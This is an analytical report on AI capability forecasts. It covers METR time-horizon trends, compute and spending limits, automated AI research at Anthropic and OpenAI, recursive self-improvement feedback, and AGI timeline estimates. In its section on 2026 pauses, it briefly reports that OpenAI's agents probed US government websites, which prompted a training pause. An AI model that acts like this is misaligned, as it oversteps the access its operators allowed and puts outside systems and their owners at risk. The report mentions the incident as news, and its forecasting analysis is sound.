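The first three trends reach the one-month threshold within ten months of one another, so the date for that threshold depends mainly on whether growth saturates at all. For the longer threshold, the choice between a linear and a quadratic trend alone shifts the date by two and a half years.

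The data contain some information about the shape of growth. In the power-law model, which allows growth slower than exponential, the estimate came out on the faster side. But the saturating curve fits just as well, presumably because it can rise steeply through the existing data and bend only afterwards. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, and the data hardly changed the starting assumption about that date. Because the data barely distinguish these shapes, a forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

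In the comments, a METR staff member pointed out that METR has data going back to 2019 and expected the older models to favour the linear trend or a power law slightly faster than exponential. When the author repeated the analysis with those models, the scores differed by only about 3 points. None of the smooth curves matched the visible bend around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 well. The author had considered a line with one change of slope at about the time of o1 but did not fit it, so the comparison leaves out the shape that best matches the speed-up described earlier.

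They also disagreed about 80% horizons. The post distinguishes between a task of typical difficulty for its length and a random task of that length. Both give the same horizon at 50% success, but at 80% the very hard tasks lower the horizon for a random task. For what was probably Opus 4.5, the post's model gives an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's figure was 42. The author concluded that METR had overstated 80% horizons roughly tenfold by assuming tasks of typical difficulty.

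The METR commenters replied that METR's curve already reflects the spread, because METR fits it to every attempt at tasks of a given length. The post's author accepted that it was wrong to call METR's figure the typical one, but doubted that it matched the random-task definition either. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, and its 80% horizons were about twice as high as METR's, not ten times lower. The statistician suspected that the post had mixed tasks timed with real people and tasks whose lengths were only estimates. Errors in the estimates would then look like real differences in difficulty and make the random-task horizon too short. The post's author found that explanation plausible, so the tenfold claim is doubtful.

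The choice between typical and random tasks affects dates less than it affects current levels. In the post's tables, switching from typical to random tasks at 80% success delays the one-month date by 11 months under the quadratic trend and by 20 months under the linear one. The author also warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

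In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander responds to people who dismiss AI forecasts on the grounds that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. He agrees that it does, but argues that this is no reason to expect the bend now. He cites UN forecasters, who kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters, who kept predicting the same for solar power growth. His prime example is the paper by Ge and colleagues, because the next AI model was far above their curve.

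That example is a fair criticism of the simple S-curve, but it makes the paper sound more confident than it was, since Ge and colleagues said they were not trying to establish a rigorous forecast. Alexander also picked his three cases because the predicted bend did not occur. His essay includes a counterexample, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, making it a good real example of stacked S-curves. Measuring how often predictions of a plateau fail would require a sample that includes the successful ones.

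His main argument concerns what to expect when nobody understands the process behind a trend. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning is that we probably aren't seeing the trend at a special moment. If we are equally likely to be at any point in its life, and it has lasted a years so far, the chance that it continues for more than y further years is

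a / (a + y)

Alexander dates the present era of AI to 2019, so a is 7. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%, and the chance that it lasts at least another seven is 50%. Seven years is therefore the median, though he calls it the average. The mean under this formula is infinite, because the probability of very long continuations falls too slowly.

The result also depends on the starting date. Alexander says that time should be counted from the trend's last change in shape. Epoch AI found such a change in April 2024, about two years before he wrote. With a = 2, the chance of another change within two years is about 50%, more than twice his figure. The rule also doesn't predict whether that change would be a slowdown or another speed-up like the one in 2024.

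It also assumes that we know nothing else, which leads to strange results. With a = 7, it gives a 25% chance that the trend continues for more than 21 years. At one doubling every seven months, a 12-hour horizon would grow to tens of millions of years by then.

A more serious problem is that the formula makes the trend less likely to end the longer it lasts. The chance of it ending is 1 in 8 in its eighth year and only 1 in 20 in its twentieth. For AI, the risk of a slowdown should probably rise with time, because progress has depended on spending and computing power that grow several-fold a year, and each further year of such growth is harder to pay for than the last. A falling risk may suit a process whose causes are hidden and stable.

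Alexander accepts that understanding the process is better than applying Lindy's law, and he asks anyone who predicts a plateau to explain the mechanism or justify departing from the law. Ge and colleagues offer a mechanism, in which growth ends when breakthroughs stop. Their model requires an estimate of how often breakthroughs as large as reasoning training arrive, but one or two examples since 2019 are too few to give a useful rate.

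## What keeps growth going, and can it last?

Spending on compute is the obvious candidate for what has driven AI capability growth, because it rose enormously in the same years that researchers converged on shared methods. The use of AI in AI research is a newer driver, and it could make progress accelerate.

### How much of the growth comes from more compute?

Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year since 2010, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al.). Gundlach and colleagues cite a gain of seven orders of magnitude from compute over roughly the decade to 2023, and a little over four from better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore supplied about 62% of the combined gain. The real share is probably higher, because much of the gain from algorithms seems to have depended on larger training runs.

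A second estimate comes from a regression by Cunningham and colleagues, in which models with 2.7 times the compute score about 6.5 points higher on the ECI. At that rate, the growth in compute should add 9 to 10 points a year, roughly two-thirds of the recent rise. But compute should also have added that much before April 2024, when the index rose only about 8 points a year, so the regression probably overstates compute's effect. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and a simple regression attributes the gains from both to compute.

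Compute has also grown faster than spending, because chips improve and labs run them for longer. A 2024 study by Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. According to a 2026 report by Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Much of that money goes into data centers for AI.

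### Why predictable returns attract money

Shared methods and spending are linked because labs extrapolate scaling laws to decide how many chips to buy, as World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes. The total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. A common architecture also makes the investment safer, because one failed project does not make the chips worthless. A company can still use them to train its next model or serve customers of the current one, or it can rent them to a competitor.

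Convergence may therefore have affected progress mainly through money. The timing suggests that it sustained the growth of compute rather than speeding it up, since compute was already growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year before 2017. That rate was easy to keep up when a bigger run cost a few thousand dollars more, but it's much harder when the next run costs hundreds of millions. Few investors would pay for that without some forecast of the result.

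Growth is also vulnerable because it depends on forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that outside investors still finance most of the labs' spending. If one generation of models fell well short of expectations, funding could shrink before any physical limit slowed growth.

### Limits on money, power, chips and memory

If the four companies kept raising their capital spending by 77% a year, they would spend about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of current US GDP. Growth at this rate is therefore very unlikely to last more than a few years.

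The physical limits may come at about the same time. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the power supply would allow training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and chip production about 9 × 10²⁹. The power limit is some 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. If training compute kept growing at its historical rate of 4.5 times a year, it would reach that limit around 2029, about six years after GPT-4.

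Epoch AI thought the main bottlenecks for chips were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one module, and the fast memory itself. Memory has since become scarce enough to affect ordinary buyers. In December 2025, the memory manufacturer Micron announced that it would drop its consumer brand, Crucial, to supply its larger customers.

Local opposition also hinders growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data center projects that developers cancelled after local protests in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, less than an eighth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, so protests have so far been a minor obstacle.

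Labs could also shift compute from other work to final training runs. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work. A lab with that split could make its final run up to ten times as large without buying more chips. This would keep the historical trend going for about a year and a half, but the lab would have to give up the experiments that produce better methods.

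### Do rising running costs undermine the gains?

A lab pays to train a model once, but it pays for computation every time the model answers. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that much of the recent progress comes from letting models think for longer, which raises this second cost along with performance. From charts that OpenAI published with o1, he concluded that a lab needs about a hundred times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model think ten times as long. Labs could afford hundredfold increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. Once it costs as much as pretraining, they can't afford another, and the main option left is to let models think for longer.

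Epoch AI replies that the cost of any given level of performance falls quickly. Its 2025 study found that the price of matching an older model's score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task, with a median of about 50. Prices can fall for other reasons, such as competition, but a drop this large must mostly reflect cheaper computation.

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right. Suppose a new ability costs $100 per task when it first appears and the cost falls tenfold each year. After two years it costs $1, so the high initial cost only delays wide use. But if each new ability costs several times as much at launch as the last one did, labs will soon be demonstrating abilities that cost more per task than paying a person, and they can't keep extending the frontier that way.

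Epoch AI found that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models. It is hard to say how much of the recent speed-up came from longer thinking, because heavier reinforcement learning and longer answers arrived within the same few months.

Running costs are also rising inside the labs. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. At that rate, a year of 250 working days would cost $150,000. That may be good value if the researcher gets much more done, but spending cannot quadruple every few months for long.

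### What the labs report about automated research

The labs' own figures for 2026 show AI doing more of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from chatbots that supplied code snippets to agents that write whole files. Claude now writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, and code output per person has risen eightfold.

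Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that in the same data, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks but completes none autonomously.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such systems still need supervision. According to Naam, OpenAI's own records show that its models finished only 86% of tasks without help, even when the tasks would have taken a person less than 15 minutes.

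None of these figures directly measures how much faster research is going. METR (2026) calculated that eight times as much code might multiply researchers' total output by about 2.8. This is the square root of eight, which a standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas) gives if researchers used to spend half their time coding. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful when a model can produce code so easily.

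Anthropic's staff reported a larger gain, about fourfold, in a survey about Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that the model helped as much as making everyone four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It considers a gain that large very unlikely.

A test on a real optimization problem also suggests caution. The Decoder reports that METR gave six models the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1% takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. Each model had a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay for a gain of about 4% from human work, but the models made only small contributions.

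### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best outside evidence appeared in November 2026. In September, Anthropic had still found no sustained twofold acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gives an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gives 1.7 times. METR's estimate is about two times, with an overall range of 1.3 to 3. Infobae explains that it is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released.

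METR is now confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In May, Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Mythos, in which case the jump would not repeat. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and METR's guess is right, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

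The effect on the company is much smaller than its employees' estimates suggest. Users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these quick polls as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, research would still have to wait for experiments, training runs and decisions.

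METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions of METR's report by arguing that naming the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster (statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If he is right, the causes are methods that others could copy, and the speed-up may soon spread to other labs.

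### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

AI can speed up research a great deal without starting a runaway process. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one for epidemics, to compare the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the number is ½, each improvement leads to half as much further improvement in the next development cycle. The effects add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is 2, so progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without feedback and stays at that pace. The effects keep growing only if the reproduction number is above one. A twofold acceleration like the one at Anthropic is therefore compatible with feedback well below that threshold.

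Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the actual strength. They multiply three quantities:

- the returns to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to triple each year
- the increase in research effort from one more ECI point
- the increase in capability from better algorithms, which they set at 6.5

The product exceeds one if each additional ECI point raises research effort by about 15%. To see how close the labs are, they spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

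Their conclusion depends on two doubtful inputs. The fourfold gain is probably too high, since technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. The figure for returns to research may be too low, since Epoch AI's estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year would roughly double it. The table shows the results of their formula with both alternatives.

| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Feedback if efficiency triples each year | Feedback if it grows tenfold |
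|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most optimistic combination exceeds one. Even that combination is generous, because human labor is only one input to research, so research effort rises by less than staff productivity. However, these are averages over a period in which AI helped little at first, and the latest ECI points may raise productivity by more. A doubling of productivity like the one staff reported after Mythos 5 would cross the 15% threshold by itself if it were real and took fewer than about 4.5 ECI points.

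Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This is close to the first two rows of the table under the lower estimate of algorithmic progress, where feedback would have to be about four to seven times as strong. His estimate may therefore differ from that of Cunningham and colleagues mostly because they disagree about how much AI helps researchers now. METR's findings at Anthropic, which came after Naam's September essay, weaken the part of his case that relies on the lack of visible acceleration.

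Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. Dwarkesh Patel expects this to matter less once AI matches the best human researchers. He compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years because a computer could check their answers. An automated researcher that worked day and night at ten times a person's speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week.

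Patel's comparison works best for the parts of AI research that take little compute to check, such as making code run faster, and less well for new architectures, which may need large test runs. Cunningham and colleagues show why speeding up only some parts of the work could produce a spurt of growth that then fades. Suppose training spends half its compute on each of two processes, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls to 55% of what it was, so training becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the improved process needed no compute at all, training would be only twice as efficient.

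An acceleration might also stay narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at optimization and mathematics but not at tasks that are hard to grade. METR's estimate for Anthropic could not show whether an acceleration was narrow or broad, because it relies on an index of tasks that are easy to grade.

Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call their calibration a very loose first draft. They do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. On present evidence, feedback is already raising the pace at one or more leading labs but is probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration unless inputs keep growing.

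### What the 2026 pauses change

Companies also deliberately slowed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

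That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

Pauses of a few weeks are hard to see in the data, because two weeks of progress at 15 ECI points a year is only about 0.6 points. Anthropic meanwhile kept training, and completed runs for three unreleased models between July and October. But future measurements will be harder to interpret, because a flat stretch could mean either that the methods are reaching their limits or that a company chose to wait.

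A pause may also delay progress by less than its own length. In the scenario Gan models, computing capacity doubles every six months whether or not labs use it for research, and quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. Without a pause, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Gan's equations imply that after a one-year pause at the start, the same progress would take about 11 months, so the pause would delay that endpoint by about five months. But a long pause might reduce revenue and therefore chip purchases, which would make the delay longer.

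### What happens if compute growth slows?

If training compute only doubled each year instead of growing 4.5-fold, the effect on progress would depend on how quickly algorithms improved. The table shows yearly compute growth multiplied by the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, with the resulting pace compared on a logarithmic scale.

| Algorithmic progress | Gain in efficiency per year | Combined growth per year | Pace |
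|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 3-fold | 13.5-fold | 100% |
| Continues unchanged | 3-fold | 6-fold | 69% |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 1.7-fold | 3.3-fold | 46% |
| Doubles its rate with AI's help | 9-fold | 18-fold | 111% |

If researchers find better methods and data independently of scale, progress slows by about a third. It slows by more than half if new methods pay off only in bigger runs, or if researchers need growing compute to discover them. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025) argue for the larger, proportional slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, partly because METR's time horizon and training compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. However, other explanations would also fit those trends.

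Shared methods would not prevent a slowdown in either case. Lagging labs could keep catching up by copying the leaders, but there would be fewer new discoveries to copy. Longer reasoning would not help much, because it needs the same scarce chips.

Automated research is the only driver in the table that could fully make up for the lost compute, and the last row is based on the assumption that it would keep working with fewer new chips. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic happened while the supply of chips was still growing quickly, so it provides little evidence about how much automated researchers could achieve without that growth.

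## How does the answer change forecasts of AI timelines?

Suppose we want to know when AI systems will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person a work-year, or about 2,000 hours. A reasonable starting point is METR's May 2026 estimate of a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, though this estimate is uncertain. The target is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or about seven doublings (log₂ 125 = 6.97).

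With a constant doubling time T, the wait is 6.97 T. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait is

T(1 − 0.9^6.97) / 0.1 = 5.2 T

The S-curves in the table also start with a doubling time of four months.

| How the time horizon grows | Wait | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 89 days | 20 months | January 2028 |
| Doubles every four months | 28 months | September 2028 |
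| Doubles every 207 days | 47 months | April 2030 |
| Four months at first, each doubling 10% shorter | 21 months | February 2028 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 4,000 hours | 32 months | January 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | | never |

The three constant rates roughly match METR's trends since 2024, 2023 and 2019, and they give dates more than two years apart even if growth is certain to be exponential. For the S-curves, the date depends mostly on whether the ceiling is above the target. A ceiling at twice the target delays the date by only four months, while a ceiling at half the target means that capability never reaches it. Someone can therefore expect an eventual plateau and still agree with an early date.

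The starting value matters less. If the true horizon in May was 8 or 32 hours instead of 16, each date moves by one doubling time, or three to seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* makes the same point with an older projection, which started from o1's 39 minutes, doubled every 218 days, and reached a one-month horizon (167 working hours) about 4.8 years after o1, in the second half of 2029. From 16 hours, even the 207-day trend reaches one month by April 2028.

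Ho and colleagues extrapolated their capability score linearly to about 4.4 in October 2028, which they translate into a horizon of 17 weeks (range 2.6 to 30). Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4, so they seem to have counted calendar weeks rather than working weeks. If so, their forecast nearly matches the four-month row.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project is a small research group that became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and overtakes people during 2027. Its forecasting model projects effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) and accounts for AI speeding up research. The original version used METR's time horizon to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as when a leading company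 would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

The model also has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. METR staff point out that changing this parameter alone, for which there is little data, can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. The worked example is similarly sensitive if the target is a longer task. For a task that takes a person 125 years, the wait from May 2026 is 31 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, 56 months if each takes four months, and 111 months if each takes 10% more time than the last.

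There is a good argument that growth must become superexponential at some point. An AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. But this argument doesn't establish when the change would come, and the horizon could double at a constant rate for another decade first.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the December 2025 model's typical dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, and attributes the delay partly to limits on electricity, data centers and chips. By April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the project reported only slightly shorter timelines. The forecasts also have a long tail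 of late dates, because the project expects growth in compute and the human workforce to slow over time.

METR's investigation at Anthropic then changed the outlook within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is now progressing at about 1.7 times its historical rate. Using several methods, they all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

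| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' self-reported productivity gains exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

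Research taste means skill in choosing which experiments to run. The first row includes no further acceleration from automation. Much of the change in the forecast therefore comes from a faster recent rate rather than from assuming that the rate will keep rising.

The agreement between the rows is weaker support than it looks, because most of them rely on the same few months of data from one company. The filtered forecast in the last row also comes from a small and unusual set of simulations, since even Kokotajlo's August version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If the model missed the speed-up because of an error, the simulations that match it may also predict later progress poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause without reaching a firm conclusion, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made errors.

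Taste may also be the hardest part to extrapolate. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's researchers credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One pretraining specialist still felt they judged ideas better than the models did, but was not at all sure this would last.

### Forecasts that expect compute to slow

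The AI Futures forecast assumes that automated research can do a lot with the chips available. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what happens if it can't. They use the knowledge production function with compute for experiments as the only research input. In the notation used earlier, the growth rate of the time horizon is then

g_h = γ(1 + λ/(1 − φ)) g_C

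where g_C is the growth rate of compute and γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The first term in the bracket is the direct effect of larger training runs, and the second is the effect of better algorithms, which themselves come from more experiments. If γ, λ and φ stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

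Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks, or 95% after a correction for how well each model balanced size and training data. But the curves flattened a little at the top, and many of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

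They then applied the formula to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining doublings fall in the slow period.

The same thing happens in the worked example if compute growth halves in May 2028. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon has doubled six times by then, so the slowdown delays the 2,000-hour mark by only four months. With a 207-day doubling time, it has doubled only three and a half times, so the delay is 23 months, to April 2032.

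The 2033 date already looks too late, because the horizon has grown faster than the paper's trend. If the 16-hour estimate is roughly right, the horizon should reach the one-month mark before compute growth slows. The formula could still be right about longer tasks. Its main weakness is that it assumes no amount of AI labor can replace experiments, which rules out runaway software progress. A version that includes labor gives the same result if growth in labor and compute slows at the same time, but automated researchers could multiply just as chip purchases slow.

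### Forecasts of different things

Published forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive range from 2027 to 2050. Some of that range comes from disagreement about growth, and some from forecasters using "AGI" to mean different milestones.

| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report 2026* | October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
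| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | AGI, demanding definition | 2050 |

The two rows from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, are more than four years apart, although the two questions have a similar number of forecasters. The harder question also requires robotics, such as the ability to assemble a model car. According to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), the Metaculus community expected AGI in about 50 years in 2020, but by early 2026 it gave a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033.

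*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Jason Lee, 2026) compares how forecasters define their milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has to imagine AI that outperforms the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, doesn't define AGI in its forecast for 2027, so nobody will be able to score that forecast properly. The report rates two of its own ten predictions from last year as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

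The institute's date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Its superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, gave 2047. A demanding definition explains part of the gap between these dates and 2027 or 2028, but probably not two decades of it. Most non-physical work happens on computers, and if time horizons on computer tasks kept doubling every few months, it would be strange for AI to need until 2050 to do that work. The experts must also expect slower growth, or doubt that benchmarks measure what matters in these jobs.

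Which forecaster seems more optimistic can depend on the milestone. A forecaster commenting on the forum version of the AI Futures post *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) expected the Automated Coder sooner than Eli Lifland did, but expected AI that beats top experts at virtually everything later than Lifland did.

### How much reliability and realism change the date

METR staff note that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, far more than METR has, so the horizon that matters most for these tasks is unknown.

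We can repeat the calculation for an 80% success rate and for some real research tasks. The first two rows of the next table assume a doubling time of four months. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, dates the three-hour mark at 80% to April 2026. The last two rows use the horizons implied by OpenAI's internal success rates in March and October, and the growth between those months.

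| Measure | Latest horizon | Doubling time | 2,000 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% | 16 hours | 4 months | September 2028 |
| METR's tasks, 80% | 3 hours | 4 months | mid-2029 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% | 2.2 hours | 5 months | late 2030 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% | 16 minutes | 19 months | about 2046 |

The last date is very unreliable, since it extrapolates the change between two months over two decades and lies well outside the range of success rates used for the fit. Still, the table shows that people who agree on exponential growth can predict very different dates because they have different kinds of success in mind. The 80% row fits Naam's pessimism about real work, while the 50% row suggests a delay of only about two years.

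An average success rate for "real work" also hides large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions. They succeeded at only 25% of programming jobs on the systems that run its models and 29% of jobs that involved building environments to train and test models. If people can't easily take over the parts that AI does badly, a forecast for automated research depends on the weakest of these abilities.

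Long projects also involve things that METR's tasks leave out, such as working with other people. It is unclear whether an AI system with a three-year horizon should be able to finish a three-year project alone, or only with as much guidance from a manager as a person would get, and METR's tests cannot settle this because they include no conversations with people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected as early as 2025 to readers who took METR's trend as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years.

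An experiment from early 2025 shows that the gap between benchmarks and work can surprise experts. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI use randomly allowed or forbidden. Economists had predicted that AI would shorten the work by 39% and machine-learning experts by 38%, but the work took 19% longer with AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, had a time horizon of about an hour. Today's agents are much better, so the result is poor evidence about 2026, but it is still a good reason not to infer productivity directly from benchmarks.

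### How earlier forecasts have fared

Most forecasters erred in the other direction on benchmarks. Todd, who joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, compared his and others' predictions with what happened.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
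| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most, so the typical panelist missed by more. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

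Mathematics surprised people the most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem was around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, though mathematicians have not yet confirmed it.

Todd attributes his forecasting errors to misjudging the shape of growth. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the older one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, although on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

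Some cautious forecasts were right, since most forecasters, Todd included, expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Nobody can score predictions for 2050 yet, and the benchmarks in the table are weak evidence of whether AI can do 90% of office work. But experts who underestimated how fast AI would gain the abilities such work requires should probably forecast earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

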